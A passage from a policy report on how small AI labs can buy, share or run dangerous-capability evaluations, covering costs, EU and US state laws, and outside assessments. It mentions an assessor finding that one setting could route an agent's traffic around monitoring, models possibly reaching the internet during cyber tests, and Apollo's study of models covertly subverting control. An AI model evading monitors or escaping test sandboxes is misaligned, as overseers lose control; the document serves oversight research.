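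Outside evaluators can check the developer's work by rerunning selected tests, reviewing whether the tests measure what they should, or examining the whole argument from the evidence to the release decision. A rerun can reveal scoring errors or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. A review of methods uses less compute and is most useful early, while the developer can still change the tests.

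Robustness means that assessors test the developer's conclusion with other methods, which they choose themselves. They might build their own tasks or try to break the safeguards.

Outside evaluators can supplement a developer's team by supplying expertise or staff it lacks, for example by designing a biology test or adding people during a busy period.

A small lab will mostly want outside evaluators to supplement its own tests, but supplementing tests isn't interchangeable with confirming them. Outsiders can confirm a lab's tests only if the lab has run some. A lab that contracts out all its testing has only the contractor's results and must pay a second evaluator to have them checked. The Forum, whose members have their own testing teams, says outside assessment can complement internal safety work but can't replace it.

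Confirmation is sometimes also the only practical choice. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to see what an attacker might achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that few organisations outside the major AI labs had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this experiment. Outside assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI changed the training process in response. A small lab with a large cluster could do the same, but it would need staff who know how to run the experiment.

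### What a lab can buy, share or only do itself

The steps of an evaluation differ in how much they depend on the particular model and company.

| Step | Buy | Share with other labs | Keep inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Specialist advice | Common routes to harm | Routes that depend on this model and how the lab will release it |
| Tasks | Cyber ranges, vulnerability searches, private tasks | Benchmarks and secret task sets | The choice of tasks |
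| Human baselines | Recruiting and timing people | The results | Checking that they fit |
| Elicitation | Prompting and scaffolds | Software | Further training and removing refusals |
| Running the tests | Extra capacity | Inspect, Hawk and similar tools | Hosting the unreleased model |
| Reading transcripts | Expert readers | Tools that detect cheating | Spot checks |
| Comparing with the threshold | A second opinion | — | The judgement |
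| Release decision | — | — | All of it |

Human baselines are the best thing for labs to share because they don't depend on the model being tested. If four labs split the $330,000 estimated in the previous section for 40 tasks, each pays about $82,000. Labs can also share tools such as optstop, which AISI has released. It saves compute by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough, and it continues testing where uncertainty is high.

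Some shared tests already exist. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of AI risk in chemistry produced in partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Chemical weapons are outside this report's three domains, but labs could share a biology or cyber test in the same way.

Secret tests are harder to share, because an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's interface reveals every question to the developer, who could then train on them, even by accident. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" method intended to keep the questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator. Its designers tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. If it also works on large agents, several competing labs could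 use the same secret test for longer before it leaked.

Other work has to stay inside the lab because danger can arise before there is a finished model to send out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught problems like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as monitoring that covers every agent staff are running. The lab has to operate those controls every day, though outsiders can check them now and then.

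### The "intelligent customer"

Nuclear companies also buy in specialist work that they can't do themselves, but they remain responsible for the safety of their sites. Britain's nuclear regulator therefore expects each licensed operator to be an "intelligent customer". The operator must have enough competent staff of its own to know what work it needs and why, specify it, supervise the contractor, and judge the result on technical grounds.

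Cyber testing shows why an AI lab needs the same abilities. OpenAI could go beyond Irregular's result for GPT-6 Astra on hardened targets, described earlier, only because its own experts could get the model to perform better.

A lab that buys a cyber test still has to make sure the contractor can contain its model, and it needs someone qualified to judge that. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting that its models might have reached the internet during tests. It worked with Irregular, its testing partner, to understand what had happened. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic then planned tighter controls over outside test environments and wider monitoring of transcripts and network activity.

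For a lab near the frontier, a minimum team would be about four and a half people:

- a lead who sets the questions, manages the evaluators and can take an unwelcome result straight to the chief executive;
- a cyber specialist;
- an engineer for elicitation and autonomy tests;
- an engineer for infrastructure and security;
- a half-time biologist, on staff or under a long contract.

Each specialist would run a few tests, read a sample of the evaluators' transcripts, and ask what the evaluators hadn't tried. This team would be less than half the size of the eleven-person team in the previous section's middle case, and its salaries would total about $1.35 million a year.

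There is a good case against requiring even this small team. Evaluators still disagree about how to test a model, whereas nuclear operators can judge contractors against decades of settled engineering practice. So one cyber specialist may not be able to tell a strong test from a weak one, and having a small team may make managers more confident than they should be. The team also works for a company that wants to launch its models. The lab could instead spend the same $1.35 million on more outside testing.

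A more serious objection is that specialists are scarce. If ten small labs each hire a biologist, the biologists spend part of the year waiting for the next model. At an outside evaluator, they could test models all year and learn from every developer they worked with.

This objection is strongest for biology, so the minimum team has only a half-time biologist, who could spend the rest of the time working for an evaluator or university. It is weaker for the other posts, because the lab needs engineers to give outsiders access and to monitor its own agents between releases. A lab that spends more on outside tests can't use a second opinion well if nobody there can explain why it differs from the first. Still, the team only has to know enough to find the weak points in an evaluation and get answers about them. A lab that can't recruit people who know that much would do better to delay its release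 than to hire whoever is available.

### Four arrangements for a small lab

As before, the costs below assume two models a year and $300,000 per employee. They also assume $90,000 in compute per model. A full evaluation takes 78 person-weeks, of which the eleven-person team supplies 66 and specialists hired by the day supply 12. Outside work costs $200 an hour, or $8,000 a week.

| Arrangement | Lab's own testing staff | First-year cost |
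|---|---|---|
| In-house | 11 | $4.5 million |
| Hybrid | 4.5 | $2.5 million |
| Fully bought in | 1 | $1.7 million |
| Pooled between three labs | 2, plus a third of a shared team of 11 | $2.4 million |

In the hybrid, the lab's own staff do 27 of the 78 weeks of work and outsiders do the other 51. In the pool, the three labs share the costs of the team's salaries, private tasks, human baselines and a test environment. The hybrid lab builds its own test environment but uses the evaluators' tasks and baselines. Evaluators with large overheads would charge more than these figures allow.

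In-house testing gives the lab the most control over timing and elicitation, and lets it build experience from one model to the next. It is also the most expensive arrangement, and everyone who reads the results has a stake in the launch date. The lab would still need an outside reviewer to meet the standard of adequacy set out at the start.

**Fully bought-in testing** is cheapest because the lab pays for specialists only when it needs them. But the lab's one coordinator would have to handle 87 person-days of access work for each model, which needs an engineer, a security specialist and a lawyer as well as a liaison. The lab couldn't judge the results, and it might not find a supplier. METR doesn't take companies' money, so the lab would have to persuade it to help or find another evaluator for autonomy.

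A shared pool of evaluators makes better use of scarce specialists, but labs would have to queue. Three labs with two models each would occupy the team for 36 of its 46 working weeks. A fourth lab would bring the total to 48 weeks, more than the team has. If two labs finished training in the same month, one would have to wait six weeks or release without a full evaluation. Any gap in the tests would also affect every lab. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently carry technical knowledge between them.

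*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and assign them to companies that opt in and pay a fee. A small lab would no longer have to compete with OpenAI for an evaluator's goodwill. The clearinghouse would need many more evaluators than the field has now, and the proposal would use the fees to pay for them.

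Pooling testing with government would cost a lab less, but the lab can't choose when the testing happens. According to Founders Pledge (2026), a charitable-giving organisation, a US executive order of June 2026 provides for agencies to test frontier models' cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. The full 30 days, about 21 business days, would meet the minimum in Charnock and colleagues' first two levels, but the testing would cover only cyber, one of the three domains.

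A hybrid of in-house and outside testing is the most practical choice for a lab near the frontier in late 2026. The lab would run its own short cyber tasks and autonomy tests, hire specialists for vulnerability searches and biology, and ask an independent group to review its methods. A review takes less of an evaluator's time than full testing, so the lab is more likely to get one. The lab should book the evaluators before training ends, send them an early version of the model to prepare with, and keep the last few weeks for testing the version it plans to release.

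## What the law asks of a small developer

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois reserve their main duties for companies with high revenue, so they don't require a lab with one hundred people and little revenue to run any dangerous capability evaluations. European Union law bases its duties mainly on the model, so it can require the same lab to run a full set of evaluations with outside evaluators involved.

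### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less, based on its capabilities. Both rules apply regardless of how many people the developer employs or how much it earns. The Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid these duties by publishing the weights.

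The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of this *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chairs who led the drafting call the Code "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A lab can refuse to sign it, but must then show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

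A lab that signs the Code must assign testing to people who have both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. As evidence, the Code suggests a doctorate or equivalent research experience, having designed a widely used evaluation, or three years' work in a relevant field. It sets no minimum number of people. The team of four and a half described in the previous section could therefore qualify, but a lab whose only evaluator was a security engineer could not test for biological weapons capability on its own.

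The team also needs adequate resources, including compute for long runs and repeats, engineers who can spot software faults and refusals, and enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could realistically do. This requirement is close to the second condition in this report's standard of adequacy, and a week of benchmarks wouldn't meet it.

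Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, and the lab must give them "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code never defines this term in practical terms. Its only guidance is that "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative.

The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises two exceptions to the duty to use outside evaluators. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply, judged partly by benchmark scores. This is the argument by comparison from the section on screening. A small lab may struggle to use it, because under the Code the lab should also know a good deal about the reference model, such as its architecture and safeguards, and a competitor may not publish these details.

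The second exception covers a lab that can't find a qualified evaluator. The lab must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the field can fully evaluate only six to twelve models a year, as estimated earlier, small labs will often be able to claim this exception honestly. But they must still do their own testing, and a lab that had planned to outsource all of it would have no evaluation.

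Small and medium-sized companies can ask the EU's AI Office for help with these requirements, and the Office may provide support or resources but doesn't have to. The EU usually defines such a company as one with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A hundred-person lab with no sales and billions of dollars in the bank could therefore qualify, unless a larger company owns enough of it to change the calculation.

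The provider remains responsible, whoever runs the tests. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with little revenue, the limit is €15 million, more than three times the annual cost of the eleven-person testing team.

### California, New York and Illinois

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A lab of one hundred people with no affiliates would need more than $5 million in revenue per employee to count as large. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the lab or the same owner controls both.

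A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, assesses its models against them and uses third parties. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments, their results and how far third parties were involved. Even for large developers, the law leaves the choice of tests and thresholds to the company and sets no minimum for outside testing.

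A smaller frontier developer has to publish only seven items with each new model: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. It does not have to publish test results. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who handle the risk of such incidents for reporting serious dangers or violations.

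The law also prohibits any frontier developer, large or small, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. It excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a small lab announces that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, based on a test in which the model refused to answer half the questions. If the lab knew about the refusals, it would have trouble defending the statement as reasonable. A lab that tests nothing and says nothing avoids this problem, so the rule gives a careless lab a reason to keep quiet.

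SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A small developer that made a false claim would violate SB 53 but face no fine under it, although other laws on deception might still apply.

New York has nearly the same arrangement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act originally covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, but the final version adopted California's definition. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and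 the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The penalties apply only to large developers. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, so the duties of smaller companies could still grow.

Illinois went further in a law its governor signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it was the first state to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Only large frontier developers need the audits, which start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

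Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law's requirements. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but doesn't have to run any tests on the model, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully.

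### California's rules for auditors and assessors

In September 2026, California passed two laws intended to create a trustworthy market for outside assessment. Neither makes a lab buy any.

The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can break into a network would not normally fit that definition, so an evaluator such as Irregular could probably do one without registering.

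AB 1405 also has strict rules on independence. Auditors can't assess work they materially designed or carried out for the client, and can't assign anyone who worked on the audited subject for the client in the past year. Their reports must describe what they didn't examine and any important gaps in their access. The ban on auditing one's own work would be awkward for a small lab that grew into a large one. If the only available biology evaluator had designed the lab's biology tests, the lab would have to find someone else to audit them.

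The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) is more relevant to dangerous capability evaluation. It requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. These organizations may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result. For a lab with no virologist, the designation could be a useful sign that an evaluator is competent.

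Under SB 813, no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. If someone sues the lab for harm, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but not conclusive. An earlier draft created a legal presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Without that presumption, a small lab has less to gain from paying for an assessment, but it also can't use a weak certificate to avoid responsibility.

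OpenAI and Anthropic supported the two laws, while business groups opposed them, MLex (2026) reported. BSA, a software industry association, argued that California was setting up an auditing regime before the necessary infrastructure existed. OpenAI said it would prefer that Congress require independent technical assessments nationwide.

### The federal voluntary scheme

Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, covers models based on their capability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies develop a classified benchmark for cyber capability, and a model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to a first group of "trusted partners".

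The scheme could apply to a lab of any size, because its benchmark doesn't exclude companies by revenue or headcount. But only developers that volunteer to participate receive its requests. The scheme covers only cyber, so a participating lab still has to do its own testing in the other two domains and decide for itself whether to release a model.

A small lab would also find the scheme hard to plan for, because the order gives no public definition of a covered model and the lab can't work out in advance whether to expect a month's delay. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation thinks this leaves nobody to catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the process. MLex reports that the administration has also faced criticism for keeping details of the voluntary regime private.

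### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals that were pending in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and in their current form none would override stronger state laws. All three target frontier AI, so their effect on a lab of one hundred people will depend on how Congress defines a frontier model or developer and whether it adds a revenue test like California's.

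The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have required transparency and third-party audits from frontier developers. It would also have overridden state laws that impose new substantive obligations on transparency, auditing or incident reporting, MLex reported. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. This would be a much larger change for a small lab than anything in the state laws, because the lab would have to convince an official that its evidence was good enough. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

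### Two ways to fall outside the law

A capable small lab can be exempt from the main American duties if its revenue is low or if it trained its model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The table applies the rules to four hypothetical labs, each with one hundred employees and a model on the market in the EU and all three states.

| Training compute | Revenue last year | European Union | State laws, once in force |
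|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | None | No systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model | No duties |
| 5 × 10^25 | $20 million | Evaluations, with outsiders under the Code | No duties |
| 2 × 10^26 | None | Evaluations, with outsiders under the Code | Basic report, incident reports, no misleading claims |
| 2 × 10^26 | $600 million | Evaluations, with outsiders under the Code | Framework, published assessments, penalties, and yearly audits in Illinois |

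Revenue is a poor measure of what a lab can do, especially when the lab is new. A company that releases its first model this year will usually have earned little or nothing last year, so it counts as small at first. Developers that publish their weights may stay below $500 million in revenue for much longer, because other companies can run the model and charge for it. A lab can also have ample funding without revenue, as Safe Superintelligence did when it raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

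The compute test excludes even more developers. If an H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $175 million. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 costs about $17 million. Arcee AI's $20 million had to cover four models and salaries, so at these prices its largest model was far below the American threshold and probably below the European one.

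That matters because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may still be dangerous. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

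Most of the year's models from Anthropic, a leading developer, therefore fell below the compute threshold that three states use to define a frontier model. Anthropic has far more than $500 million in revenue, so a single model above the threshold is enough to make it a large frontier developer. But a small lab that trained only models below the threshold would have no obligations under these states' frontier laws, however capable its models were. Many of those models could still exceed the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of the American one.

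Few small labs could match Anthropic's efficiency today. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the experiments that lead to better methods require a great deal of it. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and later modifications, such as reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention those experiments. Once the methods spread, other labs can use them without repeating the work. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 10^25 in 2028.

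Distillation widens the gap, because SB 53 does not mention the compute used to train a stronger "teacher" model. A lab that trains on the teacher's answers therefore appears to count only its own compute. The law is less clear about a lab that further trains another company's open model. The definition of a frontier model includes the compute in the original run, but a frontier developer is one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. A small lab that adds a little training to a very large model is therefore probably not a frontier developer.

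California will have a chance to fix this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they cover models at the frontier. But the department has to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether they apply to it. Compute and revenue are simple measures that a developer can estimate before training, whereas nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists. Outsiders would struggle to verify compute, though, if public estimates of it are as unreliable as Kaplan says.

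### Whether small developers should be exempt

California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the cost of testing is a reason to do so. The eleven-person team's first-year cost of about $4.5 million is less than 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but a heavy expense for a company with Arcee's budget. Such fixed costs favour companies that are already large. If they keep new developers out, customers will have fewer suppliers, and researchers who need open weights will have fewer models to study.

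The shortage of evaluators described in the previous section would also make a universal duty hard to meet. Developers would probably face long queues, or a market would develop for quick, shallow assessments that satisfy the law. Many of the models would be well behind the frontier, and for these a full evaluation adds little to a good comparison with other models.

One argument against exemptions is that a model's usefulness to an attacker doesn't depend on how many people built it. SB 53 itself finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need new legislation. The phrase about burdening smaller companies mentions only those behind the frontier, but the revenue test also exempts small companies at the frontier from the same duties.

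The revenue test also doesn't reliably separate companies that can afford testing from those that can't. According to SB 53, the category of large developers should apply to "well-resourced" ones. Safe Superintelligence would count as small under the revenue test, although it could easily pay for a full testing programme. For a company that has no sales yet, the money it has raised from investors would be a fairer measure of what it can afford.

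Some of the largest developers want mandatory tests for models above a compute threshold, whatever the developer's size. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test every model above "a threshold of compute" for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes the proposal. The proposal would close the gap for small labs with low revenue. Going by Kaplan's statement, though, a threshold of 10^26 would leave out most of Anthropic's models of that year.

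It is better to exempt small labs from paperwork than from testing. Dropping quarterly summaries, filing fees and annual compliance audits saves them money and reduces safety only a little, while dropping tests for dangerous capabilities reduces it a great deal. The law could require every developer above a low compute threshold, perhaps the EU's 10^25 FLOP, to run screening tests, and require a full evaluation only if its model exceeds the cut-offs. The six tests in the worked example took about ten person-days, which any company able to pay for a $17 million training run can spare.

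Developers would fairly object that they couldn't know before training whether they would need a full evaluation, but METR's template already deals with this by having the lab forecast when its models will pass the cut-offs. A lab might also be tempted to understate its screening scores, but a regulator could rerun the benchmarks in a few days, and anyone with the hardware could check an open-weight model's scores after release. The regulator would need its own technical staff to raise the cut-offs as safe models improved and to replace tests as they became saturated.

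## Who answers for the result when testing is bought in

A developer usually stays legally responsible for its model, whoever tests it. Accountability also means that someone has to decide whether to release the model, someone has to be able to check the evidence, and someone bears the consequences if the decision was wrong. Hiring an outside evaluator mainly changes who can check the evidence.

### Deciding, checking and bearing the cost

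The release decision stays with the lab. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An evaluator may report only what the model did under certain conditions. If a contractor reports that a model completed none of 40 attack tasks within 50 million tokens, a lab with nobody who understands cyber testing may read that as permission to release, which the contractor never gave. Each side can then believe that the other made the decision.

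When a lab does all its own testing, outsiders have to take its word for the results. An outside evaluator adds a second group of people who have seen the evidence. But if the lab has no testers of its own, it cannot check the evidence, and the public learns only what the contract allows the evaluator to publish.

Most of the cost of a serious mistake would fall on people outside the lab and the evaluator. Contracts for professional services often cap what the supplier owes the client, sometimes at the fee itself. Suppose an evaluator charges $400,000 and misses a dangerous capability, and the model contributes to an attack that causes $500 million of damage. Under such a cap, the lab could recover at most $400,000. If the lab had $50 million in assets and no insurance, it could compensate victims for only about a tenth of the damage, even if a court held it liable for all of it. A small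 lab with little money therefore has a weaker financial reason to test well than a large company, although its model could do as much harm.

### How often companies respond to outside findings

An outside evaluation makes a model safer only if the developer acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that developers do.

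Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The team classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

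For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company had publicly described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of the 40 led to binding action.

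Companies may have responded more often than this, because the study would miss any that fixed a problem quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. They sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, since details of a repaired safeguard can help the next attacker. But they also like to publicise their safety work, so I would be surprised if quiet fixes explained most of the gap.

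An unpublished fix also does little for accountability, because nobody outside the company can check that it exists or works. OpenAI changed its training process for the gpt-oss models after outside assessors had reviewed the work, which shows that a lab can respond publicly to outside review. In a day or two, a small lab that runs a handful of evaluations a year could list every adverse finding and what it changed in response, or why it changed nothing.

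### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found that changing a single setting could route an agent's traffic around the monitoring. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

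In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations that will study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. This differs from testing for dangerous capabilities, but the organisations' terms show what established evaluators could obtain from a powerful client.

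| Assessor | Subject | Length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI | Four months, six people | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | — |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | — | Lessons and findings as work progresses |

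Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Under Apollo's redaction terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information that depends on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

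Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the engineer said.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has editorial control over its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because a company's most capable models may be internal. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody besides the company's managers will see them. Transluce can also take disagreements to that committee, and will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined.

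Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of the September promise.

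Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted it as covering "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right without seeing the agreement. Apollo's freedom to speak has already proved useful, because without it they wouldn't know about the disagreement.

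### Redactions and staff who talk to evaluators

Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research progress because publishing the evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR still published a conclusion that worried many people in the field. But a reader who doubts that conclusion can't check the redacted evidence and has to rely on METR's judgement.

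Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer have only a narrow right to redact, and that the evaluator state whether each redaction matters to the conclusions. A report on dangerous capabilities also needs to separate hazardous information from commercial secrets. Nobody should publish a transcript that would help someone make a pathogen. The number of attempts, the token budget and the general method of elicitation are much less sensitive, and without them a reader can't judge a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

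Developers also want time to respond before publication. The seven principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix the problems assessors find, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But without a deadline, a developer could release the model while the evaluator was still waiting to publish.

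Evaluators also depend on employees speaking openly to them. Charnock and colleagues point out that the people who build and run safety systems may know things nobody has written down, and interviews can reveal where they see gaps. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. But an employee may hold back if the company has to know about the conversation first, as it does when unapproved OpenAI staff contact Apollo.

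The problem is worse at a lab of one hundred, where perhaps three engineers know how the team trained the model, so managers could easily guess who raised a concern. Written rules on what staff may discuss would protect the engineers and the company's secrets.

### Pay, access and personal ties

An evaluator that delays a client's launch may lose the client. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. Payment from a developer creates a conflict of interest, but a developer that invites an unpaid evaluator still controls the terms and may restrict what the evaluator reports.

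METR takes no funding from frontier labs, and Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers compute costs. Both still need the developer's permission to see anything internal, and would need it again for the next assessment. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who work on site. Charnock and colleagues warn that letting developers decide case by case whether to invite a review creates a further bias, because they may invite one mainly when they expect favorable results.

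Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a client has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

Critics also object that evaluators and developers share staff and friends. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR answered that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials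 say that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

METR's reply covers only money and the timing of one appointment. Evaluators may still be judging former colleagues or future employers. Banning everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. It is more practical to disclose the ties, rotate evaluators between assessments, and require a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have assessed. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include sections on conflict disclosures and waiting periods.

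*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators aren't independent and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from AI companies. The second argument is strong when evaluators have little time with a model. If an evaluator finds nothing in one week, the company can present that as evidence of safety, and critics then have to show that the model is dangerous. A lab can take the burden back by first writing its own claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability, then asking the evaluator to find weaknesses in that claim.

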